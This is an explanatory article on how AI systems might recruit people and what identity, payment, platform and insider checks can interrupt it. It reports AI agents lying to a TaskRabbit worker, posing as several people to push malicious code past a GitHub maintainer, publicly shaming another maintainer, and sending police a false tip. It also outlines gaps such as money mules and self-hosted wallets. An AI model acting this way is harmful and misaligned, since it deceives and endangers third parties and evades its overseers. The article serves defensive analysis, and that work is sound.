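# Countermeasures against AI recruitment of human helpers

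## Why an AI would need people, and where recruitment can be interrupted

Countermeasures against AI recruitment of human helpers are checks, limits and warning systems meant to stop an AI system from getting people to act for it, or to expose the attempt. They include identity checks on payments and hiring platforms, detection of automated job postings and persuasion campaigns, security programmes inside AI companies, and ways for people to report a suspicious approach. Banks, employers and counter-intelligence services originally built most of them to stop fraudsters, thieves and spies.

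AI agents are programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision. They can browse the web, write messages and, if given a card or a login, spend money. An agent is misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of the people who built or deployed it. This can happen even if nobody means harm. For example, if training rewards a reviewer's approval instead of a correct answer, the agent can learn to pursue approval. The extreme case is loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. Developers have no method that rules this out. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) write in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, that the leading companies cannot guarantee that their agents are aligned,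 and that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies.

A recruiting AI, meaning any AI system that gets people to act for it, may be misaligned, or it may be following a criminal's instructions. Most countermeasures act on the recruitment itself, so they apply in both cases.

### What people can supply

An AI would most obviously need people for physical work. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that relatively simple agents can already commit physical crimes through the people they hire. Hired people can drive, carry things, meet other people and report what they see or smell, so an agent doesn't need better robots for these tasks. Agents can already hire people through the website RentAHuman, which has carried more than 11,000 job advertisements, according to Semafor.

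An AI would also need someone with legal standing to sign for it. The law treats an AI as software or property, so it cannot rent a warehouse, found a company or apply for an import licence in its own right. Banks and other firms also often ask new customers for a passport and a live image of their face. An AI might forge or steal these, but a cooperative person with genuine papers can also pass later checks.

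Some data centres and laboratories admit only people with a badge. Someone inside can plug in a device, remove a disk, or access a machine that isn't connected to the internet.

Finally, an AI would need people for political cover. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* imagines an AI that takes power in one country with human cooperation, perhaps as adviser to a figurehead who wins elections or through a staged coup. That is speculation about a distant stage. On a smaller scale, a company could provide cover by claiming an AI's servers as its own, or an official could let an investigation lapse.

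### Four kinds of helper

Helpers differ in what they know and why they cooperate, and this largely decides which measures can reach them.

An unwitting contractor does a job without knowing that the client is an AI, or what the job is for. For example, a courier might accept an order to collect a sealed box from a supplier and leave it in a storage unit, with messages and pay that look ordinary. Criminal law can do little to prevent this, because the threat of prosecution cannot deter a courier who suspects nothing. Under the innocent agent principle, as Krook explains it, a hired person's liability also depends on what that person knew.

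A knowing paid accomplice works for money and understands that an AI is directing the work. For example, a man in debt might open a bank account for an AI and pass on whatever money arrives in it, keeping a tenth. He is a money mule, a person who lets someone else move money through their account. An AI can recruit an accomplice through blackmail as readily as through pay.

A persuaded supporter acts from conviction or attachment. For example, a woman who has talked with a chatbot every evening for a year might come to believe that its developer mistreats it, and rent a server in her own name so that a copy of it can run there. The nearest real case Krook discusses is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who in 2021 told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot answered that this was wise and that he could do it. Police arrested him with a crossbow in the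 grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But Chail had a mental illness and came to the chatbot with his own plan; the chatbot did not give him a task. His case is evidence that a chatbot can strengthen a person's resolve, but much weaker evidence that an AI could pick a stranger and persuade that person to serve a purpose of its own.

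An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or secrets. At an AI laboratory, a paid or sympathetic engineer could approve a change that switches off the monitoring of a model. How much an insider could help an AI depends on what the laboratory still leaves to people. Pistillo and colleagues find that senior staff still make the decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as whether to release a model, and that people still set the broad direction of research. But at the developer Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity in a week, and people read about 50 of them. With so few reviewers, a single compromised one could matter a great deal.

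The same report gives a reason to think that a misaligned AI may soon have less use for human insiders. Agents write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and by the company's estimate they led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The leading companies expect to be able to fully automate the process between 2027 and 2028. An agent that already holds an engineer's permissions doesn't need to bribe the engineer. It would need a human insider only for approvals that the company still reserves for people and for physical access to the building.

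A helper can also change from one kind to another. For example, an unwitting courier who opens a package, understands what is going on and still takes the next job becomes an accomplice.

### Who stands behind the AI

A sponsor is a person or company whose name, accounts or papers an AI uses, whether or not the sponsor understands what the AI does with them.

An AI may have a willing human sponsor. Krook describes a user who tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents then hire people to carry it out. Sponsors need not be motivated by profit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Identity checks will often let a sponsor's payment through, because the sponsor can supply genuine identity documents and a working bank account. The checks are still useful because they give investigators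 a name.

An AI may instead exceed its instructions without its sponsor knowing. Suppose a small firm tells its agent to find new customers, and the agent pays a stranger to photograph a rival's order book. The firm and its payment card are real, and the owner intended nothing unlawful, so a bank or hiring platform that checks the client finds an honest business. The owner is best placed to notice, because they can read the agent's messages and the card statement.

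An AI may instead have no sponsor, for example because a copy of it is running on servers its developer does not know about. It then starts without a name or an account, and has to steal or invent an identity, or recruit someone who will lend theirs. Once it succeeds, it is in much the same position as an AI that had a willing sponsor from the start. Identity checks are therefore most effective before that first success.

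These situations can look identical from outside. Krook also considers an anonymous user whose intentions nobody can establish. A platform that receives a job from such an account cannot tell whether a person is behind it, so a measure that depends on knowing this will often fail.

### Six steps of a recruitment

An AI without a sponsor might need computers installed in a rented storage unit. Getting people to do this would take roughly six steps, and a different countermeasure applies to each.

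1. It finds a person, by posting a job, answering people who are looking for work, or joining an online community. Platforms can look for automated postings and for coordinated persuasion campaigns. Their difficulty is the false positive, a harmless case that a check flags as harmful: a business whose agent posts lawful errands produces much the same traffic.

2. It presents an identity, such as a logistics firm with a website and a named manager. A hiring platform can verify the client before it lets the client post.

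3. It makes an offer of money, friendship or a cause to serve, or it makes a threat. Platforms can screen advertisements and messages. An employer can teach staff to recognise an approach, usually within an insider-threat programme, which combines vetting, access limits, monitoring and response against harm by insiders.

4. It assigns the task. One helper can rent the unit, another receive the crates and another connect the machines, so that none of them sees the whole, rather as the crew in a heist film may know only their own parts. Platforms can review what a job asks for, sellers can check who buys dangerous goods, and a laboratory can require two people to approve a sensitive action.

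5. It pays. Here the main measure is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, the duty of a financial or other firm to establish who its customer is before serving them. Banks carry it out, and so do many companies that exchange cryptocurrency. A self-hosted wallet, a cryptocurrency account that its user holds directly, has no company in between to do the checking. A money mule offers another way round, since the bank has checked the mule and not the AI.

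6. It keeps the person quiet, through further pay, loyalty or fear. A reporting channel, meaning a route by which a person can tell an employer, platform or authority about suspected wrongdoing, works against this silence.

Few recruitments face all of these obstacles. A persuaded supporter may work unpaid, in which case no bank is involved. An AI with an unaware sponsor passes the identity and payment checks because the sponsor is in good standing. An unwitting contractor has no secret to keep and won't know there is anything to report unless someone has explained which signs to look for. An AI without a sponsor has the most difficulty, at least on ordinary hiring platforms, because, as Krook points out, an agent needs a user's card details or login to hire there. Its identity and payment problems are largely the same, since both require a name that someone has verified.

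### What "cutting off the supply" could mean

The most demanding aim for defenders is to prevent all recruitment. A less demanding one is to limit how many helpers the AI recruits or how capable they are, so that it gets couriers but no virologist, or five people when its plan needs fifty. Defenders can also try to expose the attempt early enough to shut the system down, freeze its accounts or warn the people it is approaching.

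Exposing recruitment attempts can work where preventing them fails, because more attempts raise the chance of at least one report as well as the chance of at least one success. Suppose a check stops 95% of attempts and an AI makes 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99.4%, so the check will almost certainly fail if the AI needs only one success. Now suppose that nothing stops the attempts, but each of the 100 people approached has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. If defenders need only one report, their chance of getting it is also about 99.4%.

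Real attempts are not independent, however. An AI can learn from a refusal and choose the next person more carefully. If people don't know what to look for, the chance of a report may be close to zero for all of them. A report also has to reach someone who believes it and can act. Exposure is most useful when there is still something to switch off or someone to arrest, and least useful when the AI already runs on machines that nobody can find.

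### Helpers and the odds of an AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will. Estimates of whether one could succeed depend partly on how many people the AI would need. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, reports his team's study of whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. The team concluded that the AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to carry on without people afterwards.

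If that is right, a defence that reliably denied an AI its helpers would be enough to prevent extinction. But takeover would be easier than extinction, because an AI that ruled a living population would still have people to use and could command them openly. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that control, once lost, would probably stay lost, so the AI would not need to hurry. Measures against recruitment therefore have to work before control is lost.

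Estimates of how many people an AI would need are in dispute. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes the milestone of an AI population that could survive and grow without any humans, which she thinks is plausible within five to ten years. In a later debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. Nearly all of them are workers such as miners, power-station crews and chip-factory staff, who would keep doing their ordinary jobs for ordinary employers. An AI would not have to recruit them, so checks on recruitment would not affect them. The countermeasures concern the much smaller number of people whom an AI must get to do something they would not otherwise do. Cotra expects the two groups to converge. She argues that once an AI depends on only thousands or hundreds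 of people, a few coerced people or willing defectors become very important.

The opposing view is that a sufficiently capable AI would need few human helpers from the start, or would need them only until robots improve. Ajeya Cotra can imagine a superintelligent system directing people and robots in laboratory work until it has small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. She has also described a far later stage at which humans would be worse than useless for any physical goal and militaries would be fully automated, so a takeover would be trivial. By then, measures against recruitment would not hinder an AI, because it would no longer need human helpers.

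Lee doubts that this stage is near. He gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. His timeline differs from Cotra's largely because they disagree about what holds robots back. Both say that humanoid robots already exist in some numbers and are not yet very useful. Cotra mainly blames their software, which is improving fast, while Lee points to hands, batteries and repair costs. He expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and people to do the rest, at sites scattered around the world. Noema's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* adds that agents' need for information about the physical world grows faster than hardware can meet it.

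The countermeasures could matter for decades if Lee's dates are right, and for perhaps one decade if Cotra's are. The claim that a few helpers would suffice is harder to answer, because if it is true, recruitment is harder to expose as well as to prevent. If each person again has a 5% chance of reporting the approach, an AI that approaches five people instead of 100 faces a 23% chance that at least one of them reports it.

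## What AI agents have already got people to do

Most well-documented cases of AI agents getting people to act for them come from tests and demonstrations in which researchers or a company gave the agent a goal, and usually also an account, some money or a company's papers. To judge what an AI could do alone, one has to separate what the agent did from what its operators supplied.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

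The best-known early case dates from 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether the model could gather resources and copy itself. In one exercise, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked for help.

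According to the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's document on the model's safety tests, the worker asked half-jokingly whether the customer was a robot. The researchers had prompted GPT-4 to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It then told the worker it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

Nobody told GPT-4 to lie, but researchers suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the site for the model, which could not use a web browser in this test. The center concluded that the versions it tested could not copy themselves and gather resources on their own. The episode is good evidence that a 2023 model could produce a plausible lie when a task called for one, but it provides little evidence that the model could find and hire a helper.

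The worker was an unwitting helper, and both the CAPTCHA and the worker's question failed as checks. A CAPTCHA tests whether a person solved the puzzle, which the worker had done. The worker sensibly asked a question but had no way to verify the answer. TaskRabbit had little chance of noticing anything, because a human was operating the customer's account.

### Luna hires the staff of a shop

Three years later an agent could do the hiring itself. Andon Labs, a start-up that lets AI agents run small businesses to find out how they fail, took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company gave an agent called Luna a budget of $100,000, a company payment card and internet access, and told it to set up a shop there and run it profitably. Luna ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The shop, Andon Market, sells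 books, candles and games.

Luna got the idea of hiring from Andon's team. NBC News reports that the team gave the agent a list of early priorities, which included hiring someone to run the shop from day to day. The team also opened Luna's bank and email accounts, and it still approves significant purchases.

Andon let Luna decide how to hire. Claw Times, relaying the company's blog, reports that within five minutes of starting, Luna had created profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, written a job description, uploaded the firm's articles of incorporation and published the listings. More than 100 people applied, and Luna interviewed about 20 of them with its camera off. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon's founders, told Good Morning America that it sometimes offered a job about three minutes into the call. At other times it was strict, rejecting computer science students because they had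 never worked in a shop. The founders said they only observed. Luna hired two full-time workers.

Luna did not always tell candidates that it was an AI unless they asked. When Andon's team questioned this, it answered that AI management was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", since it would confuse candidates and put good ones off. As a result, some people applied and were interviewed without knowing that an AI was judging them. Felix Johnson, one of the two people hired, told reporters that he had been wary because of AI scams, according to Moneywise, though the job turned out to be real.

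The workers must soon have learned that an AI directs their work, because a chalkboard outside the shop advertises it as the first store run by an AI. They knowingly help an AI, but in the harmless sense of working for a wage.

Andon Labs was a full sponsor. It had a registered company, a lease and a bank account, and it legally employs everyone who works in the shop, with guaranteed pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company's promise that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone, followed by the words "For now." The articles of incorporation that the job sites received belonged to a real firm that would take responsibility for the job. Andon Market therefore shows only that an agent can run a recruitment drive with a company's backing.

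It also shows that the job sites could not tell from the firm's papers who was writing the advertisements. An agent that exceeded its instructions could have used the same papers to hire someone for a purpose Andon never approved.

Luna was better at hiring staff than at managing them. The day after the shop opened, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. It wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna only gave that worker warnings and arranged extra training. It recommended dismissal only after Andon's staff told it, in August 2026, to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. People at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal. Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner.

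Luna also looked for painters on Yelp, according to an Andon Labs blog post quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, and it commissioned a muralist. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan for the San Francisco shopfront, apparently because it had trouble with a location menu. A mistake like this makes an agent easy to notice, at least for the painter.

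Andon Labs has since repeated the experiment with a café in Stockholm. Fortune reports that the agent in charge again posted the job advertisements, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, relays the company's stories about this agent, called Mona. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff said they could not cook them, it proposed a high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put Mona's stranger purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. They argued with their manager and laughed at it, and they kept working for it. People who work for an AI for weeks learn its weaknesses, so they have more to report than a courier who does one job. But they also get used to odd requests, so they might not notice a harmful one.

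### Invented colleagues and a software maintainer

In July 2026 an agent tried to get a stranger to help it unknowingly, though no one had asked it to involve people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the filters developers use to block misuse.

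AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the test. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run. The 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Most of the 17 belonged to one long effort by one agent, so the total is a poor guide to how often such actions happen.

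That effort began with a mistake in the testers' instructions, which said that the intended solution was off limits. Mythos 5 first tried approaches within the rules. When those failed, it turned to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. To get harmful code into the project, the agent needed the approval of a maintainer, the person who decides which changes a project accepts.

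Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's account, reports that the agent researched the maintainers, got around GitHub's sign-up checks to open an account, proposed the change and emailed the maintainers posing as a human user. Later, posing as a second person, it vouched for the change in another email and praised it in the public discussion. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new name.

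Such a trick exploits how open software projects work. Maintainers routinely accept help from people they have never met, and they often judge it partly by what others think of it. Strangers who agree appear to be giving independent opinions, but if one AI controls all their accounts, the accounts after the first add no information.

People stopped it. An outside developer became suspicious of other code the agent had uploaded, opened it in a sealed-off environment, found that it was malicious and warned the maintainers. A maintainer refused the change. The agent was still pressing for approval when it reached the test's text limit. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned activity began, and shut down every run within an hour.

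The agent had passed GitHub's sign-up checks, and no payment check applied because it offered no money. The only remaining safeguard was a reviewer, who read the code instead of relying on the votes. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. A maintainer who was tired or more trusting of friendly strangers might have approved the change.

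An identity can also outlast the agent that made it. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. To keep the next agent from reusing the identity, a platform that catches a fake persona needs to remove both the account and whatever else the agent left behind, as GitHub and AISI did together in this case.

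AISI cautioned that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, and that the public cannot use the models in the configurations it tested. It also noted that the task was hard and that, in some runs, faulty instructions made it seem impossible by permitted means, but the agent acted the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. AISI could not tell how far the agent believed the people it wrote to were part of the exercise.

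### Would it have stopped if it knew they were real?

This uncertainty matters for defenders. If the agent deceived people only because it took them for characters in a test, telling it clearly that they were real might have been enough to stop it. AISI and Anthropic each investigated and published their results in October 2026.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from the record of the incident up to just before the agent submitted its change. An agent can only hold a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it periodically writes a summary of its progress. The researchers edited that summary to add facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, then had Mythos 5 continue from there in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would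 harm a real person.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 gave the right answer more than half the time when asked. But it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section explicitly instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also often attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would harm real people.

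The models' reasoning suggests how this can happen. Mythos 5, for example, often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model in the comparison. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the agent go on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they lacked the information about the training to confirm it.

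Anthropic's experiments suggest that Mythos 5 was easier to deter before the attack than during it. Bot Mutiny reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points in the record. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to include the thought that its actions might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum builds up.

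The two sets of results are reasonably consistent. AISI intervened after the agent had settled on its plan, just before it submitted its change, and found that facts about the victim made little difference. Anthropic got its large effect by intervening earlier and editing the model's own reasoning, which no outsider can do. An agent usually contacts a person only after it has made its plan. On this evidence, replying "I am a real person, please stop" would be an unreliable defence against a model like Mythos 5.

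AISI then asked how common such behaviour is. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated challenges in which they could attack outsiders but were not allowed to. Six tried at least once to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of samples and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while no other model exceeded 8%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported in September that Astra went further than earlier OpenAI models. But Astra usually stated in its reasoning that the results it received were fabricated, so it may behave differently when it believes the situation is real.

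The reasons models gave for holding back are more useful to a defender than the rates. Five of the eight models mostly reasoned that the attack would be out of scope or harmful, while Mythos 5 and two others mostly cited practical obstacles. In one excerpt, Mythos 5 cited its failure to get an email account and a CAPTCHA that blocked it from registering on GitHub. Ordinary sign-up checks therefore sometimes stopped an agent when its training had not. However, this was a simulation in which another AI model decided what the obstacles were, and during the real incident the agent got an account. Such checks are worth having because they seem to reduce the number of attempts that reach a person, but they are not reliable.

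Newer Anthropic models did better. In Anthropic's replays they began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, and in AISI's simulations Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver harmful code. AISI is unsure why. The newer models were much more likely to recognise that they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of samples. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test might behave worse when it doesn't suspect one, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

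The two organisations' findings also help show whether a developer could catch its own model recruiting people. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5, the related model it sells to the public, would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI had switched such filters off. But Järviniemi and colleagues point to a separate incident in which one of Anthropic's monitoring systems would probably have missed Mythos 5's misconduct, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look legitimate. Such reasoning can mislead a monitor that relies on the agent's explanation, but is less likely to mislead one that looks at what the agent does, such as opening a second account to praise the first.

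### Pressure, false reports and appeals

Mythos 5 tried to win over one maintainer with flattery. Another autonomous agent, built with OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, tried public shaming. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected its proposed change, the agent published an article attacking him personally. Anthropic describes this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision. It happened outside any laboratory test. The agent needed no money, hiring platform or secrecy, so most of the checks that an AI might face when recruiting a paid helper did not apply. The maintainer was protected because he knew what was happening and had colleagues and readers who could judge the article for themselves.

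An agent can also set people to work by giving them false information. Bot Mutiny reports that in October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had, during a test, used an online form to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Any officer who followed up such a tip would be an unwitting helper, doing work that an AI had started. The police complained that detecting and reporting the tip had taken two months. A public tip line has to accept messages from strangers, many of whom want to stay anonymous, so it cannot ask for identity papers as a bank would.

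Agents have also asked for help directly, as when the iLands agents emailed the news site Futurism for money in 2026. Such an email goes through no client check, so the recipient is the first person who can turn it down. If the recipient agrees, the payment service is the first company with a reason to ask who is receiving the money.

People sometimes help an AI gladly and knowingly. In 2025, the organisers of the AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI models each have a computer and share a group chat, asked the agents to write a story and share it with 100 people in person. The agents arranged a reading in a San Francisco park, which a human volunteer hosted and about two dozen people attended. The audience knew that AI agents had organised the event, and that was much of the attraction. This is weak evidence about what people would do for an AI with a harmful aim, but it suggests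 that some will turn up for an AI without being paid or deceived.

### What the agents could not supply for themselves

Together, these agents found strangers, wrote to them convincingly, interviewed them and offered them jobs. But no single agent did everything that an AI without a sponsor would have to do to keep a workforce for its own ends. Luna hired people for wages, but it used a company's papers and a bank account that its operators had opened. Mythos 5 created its own identities, but it asked for an unpaid favour, ran on AISI's computers and was trying to finish a task that AISI had set.

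An agent that could both pose as a person, as Mythos 5 did, and pay workers, as Luna did, would be a more serious concern. Money may be the hardest part to add. Mythos 5 needed only a website account to pose as a programmer. To pay two shop workers every month, it would have needed funds and a way to send them, and people gave Luna both. Paying for a single cheap errand would take much less money.

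The absence of a full case is only mildly reassuring, because most of these episodes became public through the people who ran the experiments, and an AI without a sponsor has no operator to report what it did. Even careful organisations were slow to notice what their own agents were doing. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI noticed its incident on the fourth day, through an alarm built for something else, and afterwards searched about 40,000 old test records for similar behaviour.

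Luna's forgetfulness is a better reason to doubt that such a workforce already exists, since an agent that loses the rota on its second day would struggle to keep a group of helpers busy and quiet. But Luna ran on a less capable model than Mythos 5, and developers are working to fix memory failures like these, so a defence that relies on recruiting AIs being disorganised would not last long.

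## Checking who pays: identity rules for banks, cards and cryptocurrency

An AI without a company card like Luna's needs another way to hold and send money to pay helpers. Most ordinary ways of doing so go through a firm that is legally required to verify its customers' identities.

### What a KYC check involves

American banks must collect an individual's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account for them. An AI can type in plausible answers, so collecting these details achieves little by itself.

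The bank then verifies the answers, which it can do by checking the records of a credit bureau or a public authority. If the customer applies online, the bank often also asks for a photograph of a passport and a short live video. Software compares the two faces, looks for signs of tampering in the document, and tries to tell a live person from a recording or a generated image. An AI without a sponsor should fail this step because it has no face and no passport. If it fails, the bank won't open an account for it, even for small payments.

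When the customer is a company, the bank looks for its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation sets the ownership threshold at 25% of the shares or votes and also counts people who control the company by other means, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Prevention of the use of the financial system* (2024). The American rule for banks also uses 25%. An AI that managed to register a company would still need to name a human as the company's owner.

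The bank also compares the names it has collected with government sanctions lists. This does little against an AI, because an invented name is unlikely to be on any list.

Once the account is open, software monitors it for unusual patterns, such as money that arrives and leaves within minutes, or sudden payments from a quiet account to dozens of strangers. Staff review the alerts. If they find grounds for suspicion, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with the national financial intelligence unit, which in the United States is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The bank is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. The report gives investigators names and account numbers to search, but it does not freeze the money or oblige anyone to investigate.

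Monitoring and reporting matter most when an AI has passed verification with somebody else's identity. The EU regulation, which applies from July 2027, could help because it requires a firm to carry out its checks when it doubts whether the person it is dealing with is the customer or someone authorised to act for the customer. A bank that noticed software running a customer's account could use this rule to ask the customer about it.

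### The international standard

National rules mostly follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering and terrorist financing. FATF extended these standards to cryptocurrency firms in 2018 and 2019. Its travel rule requires a firm that sends cryptocurrency for a customer to collect and keep information about the sender and the recipient, and to pass it to the firm that receives the transfer.

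According to FATF (2026), 91 of the 109 jurisdictions that answered the question (83%) had passed laws to put the travel rule into effect by July 2026, up from 73% a year earlier. But 55 of the 91 had not yet issued a finding against any firm or taken other supervisory action over the rule. These figures may overstate progress, because governments reported on themselves and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network did not answer the survey. The gaps matter because once one firm ignores the rule, the identity data go no further.

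### American rules in December 2026

American regulators spent much of 2026 removing identity rules or dropping plans for new ones. In August, FinCEN permanently stopped requiring American companies to report their owners to it, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). It will also delete the data it has already collected about US persons. Foreign companies registered in the United States must still report their foreign owners.

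Banks must still identify the owners of their company customers. The law firm Sidley notes in *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement* that these checks are now the main source of information on who owns American companies, and that FinCEN intends to change them too. A bank that doubts what a company says about its owners now has no federal register to check. In the EU, by contrast, firms will have to report any mismatch between what a customer tells them and the central registers.

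In October, FinCEN (2026) withdrew a proposal that would have required financial firms to keep records and file reports on certain transactions with self-hosted wallets. It also withdrew a proposal aimed at mixing, the pooling of many users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from.

In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a 2020 plan to collect identity data on cross-border transfers of $250 or more. The threshold for record-keeping and the travel rule stays at $3,000, according to EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026). FinCEN had argued in 2020 that criminals were increasingly moving money in small amounts. It withdrew the plan because the industry had changed in the five years since and it wanted fresh public comment, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *美國FinCEN與聯準會撤回加密貨幣旅行規則提案 250美元門檻喊卡* (2026). The same outlet notes that FinCEN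 cut the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC off from the American financial system the same day, so enforcement against individual firms continues.

Stablecoins are the main exception to this trend. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer tries to hold its value steady, usually at one dollar. It would suit an AI that pays small wages, because the wage keeps its value between the offer and the payment. The GENIUS Act of 2025, the first comprehensive American law on stablecoins, takes effect on 18 January 2027. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that a banking regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, finished its rules in October but left money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule.

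FinCEN and OFAC (the Treasury office that runs sanctions) proposed that separate rule in April. Their proposal, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), treats issuers as financial institutions. Issuers would have to monitor transactions, report suspicious ones and be able to block or freeze coins. A later proposal covers customer identification.

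These duties would hardly affect a payment from an AI to a helper. According to BDO (2026), an accounting firm's guide to the rules, the checks apply only when someone buys new coins directly from the issuer or redeems old ones with it. If one holder sends coins to another, neither becomes the issuer's customer. *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the agencies considered a "global" duty to check everyone but provisionally rejected it as unfeasible. They did keep a requirement that issuers be able to freeze coins no matter who holds them. Investigators who know which wallet an AI uses could therefore have its coins frozen without knowing who is behind it.

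### European rules

The EU has gone further on small cryptocurrency payments. Its regulation on transfers, published on EUR-Lex, requires identity data to accompany crypto transfers of any size, domestic or cross-border, if a crypto firm takes part. According to the preamble, this is because criminals can automate transfers and split a large sum into many small ones.

For a transfer to or from a self-hosted wallet, the firm collects the names of both parties, usually from its own customer. Above €1,000, it must also verify whether that customer controls the wallet, but in principle it does not have to verify who else might be using it. The regulation does not cover transfers between two people with no firm involved. It also exempts card payments used only to buy goods or services, as long as the card number accompanies the payment. A hiring site's fee for an errand might well count as such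 a payment.

Under stricter rules that apply from 10 July 2027, crypto firms will have to check customers who make a one-off transaction of €1,000 or more. Digital Watch's *EU introduces updated crypto anti-money laundering framework for 2027* reports that regulated firms will also no longer be allowed to offer anonymous accounts or handle privacy coins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hide who pays whom. The rules on self-hosted wallets may also change. The transfer regulation, as reproduced by Springlex (2023), gave the European Commission until 1 July 2026 to assess the wallets' risks and propose amendments if it saw a need.

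### One hundred helpers at $25

Suppose an AI pays 100 helpers $25 each, a typical price for a small task on a site where agents hire people. It might receive the full $2,500 in a single transfer and then send out 100 small payments.

| Rule | Threshold | One payment of $25 | One transfer of $2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: report on a cash transaction | above $10,000 | no | no |
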